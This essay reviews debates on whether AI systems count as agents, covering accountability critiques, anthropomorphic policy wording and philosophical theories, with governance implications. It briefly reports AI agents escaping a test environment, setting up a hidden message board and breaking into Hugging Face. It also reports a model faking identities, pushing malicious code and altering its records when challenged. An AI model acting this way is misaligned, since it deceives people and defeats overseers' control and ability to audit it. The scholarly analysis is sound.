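Even without agreement on what agency is, a regulator could rely on facts that an inspector can check, such as which tools an agent has, what it can change, which actions need approval by default, whether a user can stop it and whether anyone has tested the complete agent. The index shows that companies often do not publish these facts, and Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory. The scales are also good enough for coarse distinctions. Any reasonable assessor would rate a driverless car higher on efficacy than a chatbot without tools.

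A single level for a whole product would be much less reliable, since changing one setting can move Claude Code by two levels or more. A legal limit would have to name the configuration and environment it covers, as Feng's certificates do, and someone would have to reassess the agent after each important change. A goal-directedness score could not yet support a legal threshold, because the available tests are small, the result depends on the outcomes the investigator picks, and a low score does not show that a system is safe.

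Figures on how autonomously AI systems operate in use would be valuable, but the companies hold the records and choose the definitions. Anthropic's studies cover only its own models and used Claude to do the classifying. The study of 400,000 sessions also excludes non-interactive use of Claude Code, which is a substantial share of the total. To compare companies, a regulator would need access to logs and a common definition of human involvement.

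Anthropic argues from its data that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the concern that users approve actions without reading them also supports it. The argument has little force against a narrower rule like Singapore's recommendation that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. If only 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, requiring approval for those would seldom interrupt anyone. Recognising such actions in advance is harder, and Feng and colleagues list it as an open problem for agents that must decide when to ask.

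## The objection that talk of agency hides the people responsible

Every scale in the previous section rates software for its agency. Some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners think this is a mistake. They argue that people who describe software as deciding and acting will be slower to ask who built it, who chose to use it and who should answer for the damage. The objection long predates AI agents. Its main source is Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*.

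### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame. A person is to blame for a harm if something they did caused it and what they did was faulty, and an accountable person steps forward to answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* places Nissenbaum among several authors who wanted to recover this idea of answerability from the narrower question of who must legally pay. She feared that as computers took over people's work, there would be more and more harms for which nobody stepped forward. She identified four barriers:

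- Many hands. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose work caused the harm. Separate teams write parts of the software, which then runs alongside other companies' programs on hardware from somebody else.
- Bugs. Programmers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, so nobody counts them as anyone's fault.
- The computer as scapegoat. People who have blamed the computer tend to stop looking for a human explanation.
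- Ownership without liability. Companies claim strong property rights in their software and use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argued in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning had strengthened all four barriers. More hands are involved because one team may define the problem and collect the data, another may choose the type of model, and others may train many versions, pick the best and monitor it after release. Often they start from a model that a different company trained for general use. Bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose between versions. Cooper and colleagues think investigators can trace such harms, but only with considerable technical work.

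Machine learning also gives developers better excuses for errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94 percent accurate in testing. When it misses a tumour, its developers can say they always expected some mistakes. If its accuracy falls in use, they can call the drop a bug, although their own negligence may have caused it. They are likely to offer one excuse if someone rejects the other, and both leave out the fact that people decided 94 percent was good enough.

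Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues worry that developers who call a system intelligent make it sound as if it could deserve blame. They also give an example of mathematics being used as a scapegoat. When ProPublica reported racial disparities in the COMPAS risk scores, Northpointe pointed to the conflict between different measures of fairness. Chouldechova proved that the conflict is real, but people still chose which measure the scores would satisfy.

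Companies that own algorithmic systems cite trade secrets when they refuse independent audits. Some also blame users for the system's failures. Cooper and colleagues point to accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, after which the company could say that drivers had misused the feature, even though its name suggests that it drives the car.

Chan and colleagues cite both papers and agree that attention should go to the companies, developers and regulators. They reply that calling a system an agent does not excuse anyone, because they define agency separately from responsibility. An agent has a principal, and principals can be held responsible for their agents, as employers are when they negligently hire someone who then causes harm. They would also look beyond individuals to the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to release systems quickly.

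This is a good answer to the worry about scapegoats, since nobody thinks a shop owner is blameless just because the manager makes her own decisions. It is a weaker answer to the problem of many hands. An employee usually has one employer, but an AI agent's principal could be the user who set the goal, the company that runs the service, the company that trained the model, or one of several that supply the tools. Listing incentives and culture among the causes may be accurate, but it also gives each company something else to blame.

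Cooper and colleagues propose a more practical remedy, in which institutions decide in advance who must explain a system, for which harms, to whom and under which circumstances. They also favour strict liability, which makes the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even if nobody can prove fault. Both measures would work whether or not people called the software an agent.

The same is true of most of the barriers. Only the scapegoat barrier depends much on whether a system is called an agent. Developers of risk scores and image classifiers, which hardly anyone calls agents, have used the excuses that Cooper and colleagues describe. The barriers also aren't permanent. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed discrimination as an unavoidable property of machine learning, but fairness researchers instead made it something developers were expected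 to correct.

### Whether designers are in control

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio moved the argument from accountability to language in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). They complained that the word "autonomy" misled both researchers and the public by encouraging them to attribute something like human autonomy to machines. They also described "sociotechnical blindness", the failure to see the people involved at every stage of designing and using an AI system. To correct it, they proposed using the term "AI system" only for the software together with the people and institutions around it, and calling the software alone a "computational artefact".

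Their example is a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on criteria its designers have written. When two companies tie, one version of the program asks the user to choose, while another picks at random. The second version is more autonomous, in the limited sense that no person intervenes while it runs. It is also harder to predict. But its designers chose to have it break ties at random, and they also decided what it could buy and how.

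In this account, people find autonomous software unpredictable mainly because they do not know what input it will receive, which does not make the software free. The owner of a robotic vacuum cleaner cannot predict which way it will turn next, but can be confident that it will not climb the walls, because it lacks the parts to do so. Johnson and Verdicchio concluded that the behaviour of such artefacts is "in the control of the humans that design them".

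Chan and colleagues quote that conclusion as an example of the view they reject, but the two sides are closer than this suggests. Johnson and Verdicchio describe AI research as designing artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer having fully specified their course of action, which is nearly what Chan and colleagues mean by underspecification. The two sides disagree about how much control the designer keeps.

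Chan and colleagues have the better case on that point for recent systems. A programmer wrote the share-buying program's criteria, so a person who knew them and had the same market data could work out what it would buy. A language model's criteria for choosing its next command come from training, and a person cannot find them by reading the code. The physical limits that make a vacuum cleaner safe are also much weaker for an agent that can write and run its own programs. Designers still control a good deal, including which tools the agent has and whether to release it, but they do not control each thing it does.

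Conceding that designers do not fully control their systems need not weaken the case for holding them responsible. People already answer for things they control only in part, such as dogs and employees. Critics who insist on full control may even weaken their own case. If responsibility depends on control, a company could escape it by showing that its system surprised everyone. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. A rule that makes companies answer for systems they knew they could not fully control would not allow that defense.

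### The myth that conceals decisions and labour

Daniel Leufer, who argued in 2020 that AI agency is a myth, is especially concerned with news coverage. On his website AI Myths, he criticises the headline "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" Researchers had in fact used machine learning to analyse a survey of which streets people found beautiful, then edited pictures of ugly streets to look like the beautiful ones. Leufer suggests a duller headline about researchers with a computer program that can help to design cities.

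Crediting the designs to "an AI" may make readers curious to see what it comes up with, but the duller version, which mentions the survey, lets them ask better questions, such as who took part. If most respondents were young, white and middle class, the program might simply help to gentrify the city.

Leufer also wants readers to see the human work that the word "AI" hides, such as labelling data for low pay and listening to recordings from voice assistants to find the assistants' mistakes. Some recordings captured people having sex or talking with doctors. The writer Astra Taylor calls misleading promises of automation "fauxtomation". Instead of "robots are taking our jobs", she would say that capitalists are investing in robots to weaken and replace workers.

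Critics also worry that talk of agency could influence the law. The clearest example is the European Parliament's 2017 proposal to explore a status of "electronic persons" for robots that make autonomous decisions. In a section of AI Myths, Rachel Jang argues that such a status could let companies evade responsibility, and that existing legal doctrines could already make the suppliers or owners of AI systems pay. More than 150 experts signed a letter opposing the idea, and the European Commission did not adopt it.

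Chan and colleagues strongly agree that talk of AI can mystify the technology and hide exploited labour, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who assume software cannot have agency will not recognise when they are giving up their own agency to it. In the case of the hiring agent from the 2024 visibility paper, "The agent rejected 400 applicants" leaves out the managers who gave it the task. "Managers used a tool to reject 400 applicants" includes them but suggests that they chose whom to reject, when they may never have seen the names. A complete account needs to cover both the people who gave the system its freedom and what the system did.

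A recent incident is harder to rewrite than the headline about cities. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their testing environment, set up a hidden message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Leufer's method would usefully add that OpenAI was running the agents in an environment that failed to contain them. But if no employee chose the later steps, a sentence about employees alone would leave out most of what an investigator needs to know. METR and Redwood Research used 70,000 of the agents' own messages as the basis for their report on the incident.

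### Mental words in official documents

Since governments began publishing guidance on agents, critics have paid more attention to its wording. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that human-like terms in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers, deployers and institutions, and recommends more operational language. Two longer papers from the same year try to show where the wording is mistaken.

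In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reviewed eleven definitions and descriptions of agentic AI, most of them from public bodies. They most often object that the documents credit software with human faculties. They think this leads regulators to supervise a system's supposed judgement when they should inspect its instructions, permissions and access controls, all of which people set.

One of their examples is guidance that the government of New South Wales issued in October 2025. It describes AI agents as able to "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". The table replaces each of these verbs with a description of what typically happens in an agent built on a language model.

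| Verb | Description without mental terms | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | A program adds files, messages or tool results to the model's input | Very little |
| Plan | The model writes a list of steps, which the program includes in later inputs | That the steps depend on one another and serve a goal |
| Reason | The model produces intermediate text before its answer | That the intermediate text can improve the answer |
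| Decide | The program runs whichever command the model has produced | That the model could have produced others |
| Learn | A database stores text from earlier runs, and the program adds some of it to later inputs | Very little, as the model itself stays the same |
| Act | The program sends a command to a tool that the operator has connected | Very little |

The combined definition might read: "An AI agent is a program that repeatedly sends text to a language model, runs the commands in the model's output and adds the results to the next input, until it meets a stopping condition. The organisation deploying it chooses its instructions, its tools and which commands need a person's approval."

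The new version has the advantage of naming a responsible organisation and listing three choices that an inspector could check. It also corrects a likely misunderstanding about learning. Osmond and Jego explain that developers normally fix a model's parameters before deployment, so an agent that seems to remember a customer is usually rereading stored text. An official who believed the agent was changing itself might demand repeated certification of the model and overlook the database.

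The main thing the rewritten definition leaves out is the agent's goal. It covers both an agent that follows a fixed routine and one that finds its own way to an outcome, without distinguishing them. Someone deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs to know what it is likely to aim for and whether it will try another route when the first is blocked. "Plan" and "decide" convey that quickly, if imprecisely. The rewritten definition also applies only to agents built around language models, so it would exclude a driverless car that is not built around one.

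Osmond and Jego do not avoid mental verbs either. They define an agentic system as one that pursues goals by "perceiving context" and "planning", with human feedback to guide it. Their objection to "levels" of autonomy is too strong. They say that autonomy is a difference in kind because a system either runs in a loop with tools or does not. But Claude Code runs in such a loop whether its user approves every command or none, and the difference between those settings matters a great deal.

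It is not clear that the wording has misled regulators in the way Osmond and Jego describe. The British Information Commissioner's Office writes of agents that plan and reason, but places every duty on the organisation using them. Singapore's 2026 framework uses the terms "independent planning" and "decision-making", yet it recommends limits on tools, permissions and access, much as Osmond and Jego would like. They did not review that framework, and their Singapore entry concerns a general one from 2020.

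In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue more ambitiously that words such as "learning", "trust" and "values" bring assumptions about human psychology into the rules for AI agents. For instance, a manager may reasonably give more freedom to an employee who has behaved well for years, because the record is evidence of character. But an agent's record shows only how it performs in the conditions it has met so far. A company that treats that record as proof of trustworthiness may expand the agent's permissions just before the conditions change.

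They apply the same reasoning to an agent's explanations of itself. Some developers have a model criticise its own output and keep the criticism as a safety record. Lasser-Chere and colleagues object that the same process generates both texts, so the criticism is not independent evidence that the output is sound. They recommend records captured by separate software. This is sensible advice, and it does not depend on whether anyone wrongly blames the agent. (Akidau and Millstone work for Redpanda, a company that has developed a system for supervising agents.)

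An organisation that describes its agent as complying, learning or expressing intent can draw attention away from the people who configured it, which Lasser-Chere and colleagues call "institutional responsibility laundering". M. C. Elish had earlier used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a machine they could not really control. Lasser-Chere and colleagues worry about the reverse, in which blame falls on the machine and therefore on nobody. They propose a list of questions for reviewing documents and a set of replacement terms, including "output selection" for "decision". Under their proposal, every output would be traceable to a named person.

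Lasser-Chere and colleagues' main example is the EU AI Act, which prohibits certain systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative" techniques. They say this treats the software as having intentions and encourages regulators to look for them. The wording is awkward, but the Act still identifies someone to fine, because it prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and only people and organisations do those things. It also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the objective.

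Their other example is Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in February 2023. Microsoft said long conversations could confuse the model, and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues suspect a more technical description would have drawn attention to other remedies, such as software that detects when outputs drift from their usual pattern. They admit they cannot show this, and that the limit was defensible anyway. They describe their whole paper as conceptual, not empirical.

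### Keeping the word and disclaiming the mind

Even a complete change of vocabulary might not stop people from seeing minds in software. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched triangles and circles move about a screen and described scenes of pursuit, conflict and fear. A chatbot that writes fluent sentences in the first person suggests a mind much more strongly than silent shapes do, and Freire and colleagues think people may still get that impression when they know it is a computer.

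They still think wording matters. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" presents ChatGPT as a speaker who means something. They list 21 concerns about treating AI as human-like, ranging from users' mistaken beliefs and emotional attachment to effects on institutions. They advise describing each capacity separately and claiming no more than the evidence supports. A system may be able to pursue a goal without having feelings or moral responsibility.

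They therefore use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some operational autonomy while people set its objectives, limits and conditions of use. The 2025 AI Agent Index makes a similar compromise, using "agentic" as shorthand while disclaiming any suggestion of human-like intention. This works well inside the index, where readers can see the criteria behind the word, such as making three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It is less reliable elsewhere, because advertisers and journalists can repeat the word without the disclaimer.

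Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency* (2025), would reject the compromise. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they contest the assumption that agency is a property of an individual, and they regard talk of a model's "increasing agency" as hype. Claude Code's ratings support part of this argument, because they change with the permissions its user grants and so describe an arrangement between people and software more than the model alone. But such arrangements can still be compared, and in some of them the software does far more without a person than in others.

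### The factual claim

Much of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about how the systems work. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records. One person reports that the agent decided to delete them, and another reports that the company allowed its software to run deletion commands without approval. The critics predict that readers of the first report will blame the company less. Chan and colleagues expect that people can accept that the agent acted on its own and still hold the company responsible.

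That is a question about readers, and neither definitions nor close reading of official documents can settle it. Cooper and colleagues show that companies have excuses available, and Osmond and Jego show that officials use mental verbs, but neither shows that the verbs make the excuses more successful. Chan and colleagues, for their part, offer no evidence that people who deny machine agency are slower to notice a loss of control.

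An experiment could give people the two reports, with the same facts in each, and ask whom they hold responsible. It would also have to measure whether blaming the agent leads people to blame the company less, because they can blame both. Even a clear result wouldn't show how a court would decide, because a judge has to apply legal duties to a particular defendant and hears much more than one sentence about what the agent decided.

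## Whether algorithmic systems are agents at all

Whether the word "agent" is accurate is a separate question from whether it misleads people. Chan and colleagues could leave accuracy aside because they only compared systems with one another. Deciding whether a program acts requires an account of what acting is, and philosophers offer several. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) starts from the standard definition of agency, the capacity to act intentionally, then turns to alternatives because it is hard to attribute mental states to machines. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents, warns software engineers that agency means something rather different in philosophy than in their own field.

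An example shows the differences. A traveller asks an agent built on a language model for a flight to Lisbon and a hotel, for no more than £400 in total. The agent finds a flight for £290 and a hotel for £130, which together cost £420. It then searches for flights leaving a day later, finds one for £240, and pays £370 for that flight and the hotel. It also saves a note that the traveller dislikes early departures.

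### Acting for reasons

The standard view owes most to two twentieth-century philosophers, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises their arguments. Anscombe argued that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and the agent's reasons answer that question. Davidson described a reason as a belief paired with a "pro-attitude", such as a wish. The pair must both make sense of the action and cause it.

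A human assistant who booked the later flight could explain that she wanted to stay under £400 and believed the later flight was cheaper. The booking agent has something similar, with the budget in its instructions and the fare in its search results. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a representation of what things are like and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved. By those definitions, there are good reasons to count many AI systems as agents, including the booking agent.

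Other definitions of belief are stricter, but *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys a range of theories and concludes that many of them allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. One theory, for instance, holds that thinking takes place in an inner language, and these agents keep their plans in English. The main exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by the role that scientific psychology finds it plays in humans. A language agent's internal workings differ so much from a person's that a psychofunctionalist may deny that it has beliefs.

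A common objection is that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, and so may only be repeating patterns in text. *Can AI systems have free will?* replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that having beliefs might well help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical matter. An engineer could easily run part of the test on the booking agent by raising the later fare in the search results and seeing whether the agent changed its choice. If it booked the same flight at any price, the fare it had read did not cause the booking, and Davidson's condition would fail. Asking the agent for its reasons would reveal much less, since a language model can write a plausible reason for a choice that something else produced.

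Corporations are an older difficulty for the standard view. They sign contracts and carry out plans, but no corporation has a mind in the way its directors do. Fourie recounts three positions:

- Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn the intentions of individuals into a decision of the corporation itself.
- Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members. Only people have intrinsic intentions, which reside in a conscious mind, and a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.
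- Christian List defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and acts on both. Well-organised firms, courts and states meet that definition.

The standard view can therefore count corporations as agents if it defines belief and desire by what they do, as List does. But the booking agent also qualifies under that definition. Requiring a conscious mind, as Velasquez does, can exclude the software, but it also implies that companies do not really act. To count companies as agents and exclude software, a philosopher would need some further difference between them, such as the fact that a company's decisions pass through people who have minds.

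### Ascribing goals in order to predict

One of the earlier measures of goal-directedness relies on Daniel Dennett's account. Taking what he calls the "intentional stance" means treating something as having beliefs and goals because this helps to predict what it will do, whatever is inside it. When the first flight and hotel came to £420, an observer who assumed that the booking agent wanted a trip under £400 could have guessed that it would try other dates. The observer could not practically have predicted this by reading the model's billions of parameters. The booking agent is therefore an agent in Dennett's sense.

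*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) argues that software's goals do not exist merely in the observer's mind, because describing software in terms of goals picks out objective patterns in its behaviour. This is a reply to the objection that such descriptions are useful but the software is really just a mechanism. Not everything has such patterns. Supposing that a chess program wants to capture the queen makes the program easier to understand, but supposing that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing, since the calculator does not keep seeking out any state.

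A harder problem is that several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with dogs. People know roughly what a dog wants, so when it creeps towards unattended food they can work out what it believes. They are often unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes. Suppose the booking agent had paid £390 when a trip at £370 was available. It might have believed that the cheaper seats had gone, or it might have had a goal other than a low price.

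The problem is less severe for agents that act than for chatbots that only talk. An investigator can rule out some explanations by using the booking agent's log, which records the fares it read before it paid, and the goal the traveller supplied. The investigator is still assuming that the agent was pursuing that goal, which is the assumption safety researchers most want to check.

### Three criteria and a level of abstraction

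In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed three criteria for agency, none of which refers to minds. An agent is interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. An observer must apply all three at a chosen "level of abstraction", the set of features the observer takes into account.

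A machine that Donald Michie described in 1961 shows why the level matters. It plays noughts and crosses using 304 matchboxes, one for each position it may face, filled with coloured beads that stand for moves. To choose a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that led to it, and after a draw or a win adds more of the same colours. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, but over a long series the machine changes how it plays until it stops losing, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can see into the boxes finds a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. At that level the rules have not changed, so the machine is not an agent.

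Observers can disagree about the booking agent in the same way. To the traveller it is interactive, because it responds to prices, and autonomous, because it works through the task without further instructions. It also seems adaptable, because next month it will avoid early departures. An engineer who knows that the model has not changed, and that the software only adds a saved note to its input, may deny that it is adaptable and therefore that it is an agent. People choose the level at which to describe the system to suit their purpose, so the disagreement is less arbitrary than it sounds. An engineer looking for a fault has to inspect the code, which a traveller deciding whether to rely on the software cannot do.

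Floridi and Sanders also call some agents moral agents because their actions can cause good or evil. Such agents need no free will, mental states or responsibility, an idea Floridi and Sanders call "mind-less morality". *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) responds from the designer's perspective. It argues that software controlled by a fixed table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

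The main objection is that the three criteria admit too much. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, points out that an octopus's tentacle meets all of them. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle determines where to bend without help from the brain, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after it is severed. It also appears to store movement patterns learned from experience. Yet few people would call a tentacle an agent. Bending towards the mouth counts as fetching only because an octopus wants to eat, and the same movement in a severed tentacle might be mere twitching. Figà-Talamanca concludes that an agent also needs "functional unity", which means that it both generates and pursues its own goals.

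Defenders could reply that the criteria describe artificial agents, which differ in kind from natural ones. Figà-Talamanca answers that a different kind of thing should have a different name, and suggests calling AI systems "scaffolds", parts of the environment that people use and modify for their own purposes.

The comparison with the severed tentacle fits the software of 2004 better than it fits the booking agent. The tentacle's movements are ambiguous, but a stranger who read the booking agent's log could easily tell that it was looking for a cheaper trip. The traveller still supplied that goal, so the objection now rests entirely on the claim that an agent must generate its own goals. Counting too many things as agents is a fault in a theory of what agency is, but it matters less to someone who wants a list of the things that can cause harm without a person choosing each step.

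Floridi has since described AI as agency without intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a Floridi lecture, says that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". In this description, the booking agent arranges a trip without knowing what a trip is. Part of Floridi's evidence in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) was that a chatbot could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Floridi expected developers to correct such mistakes quickly, so they were never a secure basis for denying that AI is intelligent, and the claim about agency does not depend on them.

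*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disagrees with both halves of the description. It questions whether language models lack intelligence, and it proposes a narrower notion of an agent as something that things can be "up to". By that standard, the booking agent is a mixed case, because the choice of flight was up to it but the decision to travel was not.

### A profile in place of a yes or no

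Dung gives each system a profile on five dimensions. Two of them, efficacy and planning, come from Chan and colleagues, so the borrowing between philosophy and governance has gone in both directions. The booking agent's profile might look like this:

| Dimension | What it requires | The booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and returning to them after a disturbance | Present: it looked for another flight when the first was too expensive |
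| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Low: it waits for a request |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Moderate: it can pay, but only through the tools it has |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another, with a learned sense of what is useful for later steps | Some: it has to fit the flight and the hotel into one budget |
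| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, which takes beliefs and probably the ability to reflect on one's reasons | Doubtful |

The last row contains the standard view in a demanding form. Dung thinks that acting for reasons takes more than having beliefs, and that it may also require an agent to recognise its reasons as reasons and approve or reject them. On Dung's account, a system without this ability can still be an agent, because agency requires only minimal goal-directedness, which even bacteria have.

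Chan and colleagues did not specify how to weight their characteristics of agency. Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system is higher on a different dimension, the rule does not rank them. For example, a video-game program that runs without prompting has more autonomy than the booking agent but affects only a virtual world, so neither has more agency overall. The rule is clear but would not help a regulator who needed a single threshold.

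Critics can object that Dung's account assumes from the start that artificial systems could be agents, which is the point in dispute. Dung defends the assumption as useful for comparing systems, and adds that without it, a machine that behaved and functioned exactly as a human does would, oddly, fail to be an agent merely because of what it was made of. This is a good argument against the view that agency requires biological material, but it has much less force against objections based on how current software is organised.

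### Systems with something at stake

Enactivists make that second kind of objection. They explain the mind by the way living things maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply three conditions from earlier enactivist work, all of which a system has to meet:

1. Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its environment.
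2. Normativity: its norms arise from what it needs in order to continue.
3. Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does. A hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement but has not acted.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It makes its own membrane and internal chemistry, which is why sugar is good for it and some other substances are poisonous, and it adjusts its swimming accordingly.

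Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models do not qualify as agents. A model does not sustain itself, since people run and maintain it. It is also unclear what the individual would be, because the text being processed, the model's parameters and the hardware are all candidates. Its standards of success come from training and from users. They partly concede the third condition. A model on its own only responds to prompts, but it becomes more of a source of what happens next when software feeds its outputs back to it, as in an AI agent.

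The booking agent most clearly fails the second condition. If it had spent £900, the traveller would have been worse off, but nothing would have happened to the agent. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that it carried out an operation, which people can interpret as serving an end, but did not perform an action. They accept that someone who thinks of the mind as information processing can comfortably call language models agents.

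An obvious objection is that human assistants also book trips for other people, within budgets they did not set. The enactivist reply is that an assistant adopts the task because it serves wider interests, such as keeping a job, which help to maintain that person's life and identity. A harder case would be software that had to earn money to pay for the computer it ran on, and that stopped running whenever it failed to pay. Figà-Talamanca considers a milder version, a self-driving car that takes itself to a petrol station, and answers that the software is preserving the car and not itself. That answer would work less well in the harder case. None of the three conditions requires a system to be biological, so enactivists would have to judge whether such a program meets them.

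Each verdict on the booking agent follows from a premise about what agency is, and all of them are compatible with the same account of what happened in the booking:

| Account | Verdict | Premise that produces it | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view, with List's definition | Agent | Beliefs and desires are representations that guide action | Evidence that the fares and the budget did not affect its choice |
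| Standard view, with Velasquez's | Not an agent | Real intentions need a conscious mind | Evidence that it is conscious |
| Dennett | Agent | Assuming a goal helps to predict what it does | A simpler description that predicts as well |
| Floridi and Sanders | Agent to the traveller, but perhaps not to the engineer | Adaptability depends on which features the observer considers | A different level of abstraction |
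| Dung | Agent, with a low score for autonomy | Minimal goal-directedness is enough | Evidence that it gives up when conditions change |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Not an agent | Its norms would have to come from its own need to continue | A design in which it sustains itself by what it does |

An engineer could investigate the first, third and fifth rows with experiments. The other three depend on how an agent is defined, and building more capable models will not settle them. Barandiaran and Almendros, for example, say that their conditions concern something more fundamental than performance.

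### Legal agency without moral agency

Fourie thinks much of this debate treats agency as if it were always moral agency. Fourie's typology separates three questions: whether the agency is legal or moral, whether the agent is individual or collective, and whether it is human. Their combinations give eight types, which Fourie classes as conventional, contested or controversial.

| | Legal agency | Moral agency |
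|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional: an adult who signs a contract | Conventional: an adult who makes a moral choice |
| Human collective | Contested: joint authors who are liable for libel | Contested: a nation that bears responsibility for past atrocities |
| Individual non-human | Controversial: an animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial: an AI system as a moral agent |
| Non-human collective | Conventional: a corporation that owns property and can sue | Contested: a corporation that bears moral blame |

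The distinction between the two columns comes from Immanuel Kant. Legality concerns outward conduct and whether one person's choices can coexist with everyone else's, while morality concerns the motive. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only for fear of being caught has fully satisfied the law, though a moralist might object to the motive.

Fourie also distinguishes legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create them through one's own actions, intentionally or not. A newborn has legal personhood without legal agency, since it can hold rights but cannot make a contract. Neither definition includes conscience or good motives, and corporations have long had both statuses, though philosophers still argue about whether corporations can be morally to blame. Legislators could therefore give an AI system some legal agency without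 deciding that it was a moral agent, which Fourie thinks no current system is likely to be.

Fourie suggests that legal agency could supplement the responsibility of developers and owners, because some behaviour is difficult to attribute to a particular human decision. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The typology shows that legal agency is a coherent option, but whether to adopt it is a question about legal personhood and liability.

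The typology fits groups of AI agents less well. As a non-human collective, the 1,200 OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 would share a row with corporations. Fourie calls the legal agency of corporations conventional, but no legal system has a settled way of treating a group of programs. Corporations also act through human directors and employees, so their long legal history is good evidence that a legal agent need not be a single human mind, but weaker evidence that it can exist without any human minds.

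### Which governance questions need an answer

Most practical rules for agents do not depend on any of these accounts. Under Singapore's guidance, a company would limit the booking agent's tools, log what it does and have a person approve the payment. An enactivist and a follower of Dennett could both support all three measures. Cheong and colleagues similarly advise teams that use coding agents to decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, keep its proposed changes small enough to review, and record who approved what. They worry that an agent adding a feature also sets details such as how long the feature keeps users' data, and that a developer may then approve the whole change without anyone having made that choice deliberately.

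Researchers can also study a machine's moral effects without calling it a moral agent. Brey (2014) offers the term "moral factor", meaning any component of a network that has moral implications, as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts. Software can also be unsafe even if it is not an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros criticise people who dismiss language models as simple statistics and who conclude that most of the risk comes from others taking the models seriously.

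To predict what a system will do when something blocks its way, a safety team needs to know whether the system keeps pursuing an outcome, which is goal-directedness in Dennett's and Dung's minimal sense. The team can make this prediction without knowing whether the system has norms of its own or understands what it is doing.

Rules against deception by AI depend more on the philosophy. Lying means saying something the speaker believes is false, so a test for lying has to establish what the speaker believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that language models often contradict themselves, and that when a model takes no actions, it is not obvious which of its statements reflects its real belief. A regulator could avoid this difficulty by prohibiting outputs that mislead users, whatever the system believed. The EU AI Act does something similar by covering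 systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour.

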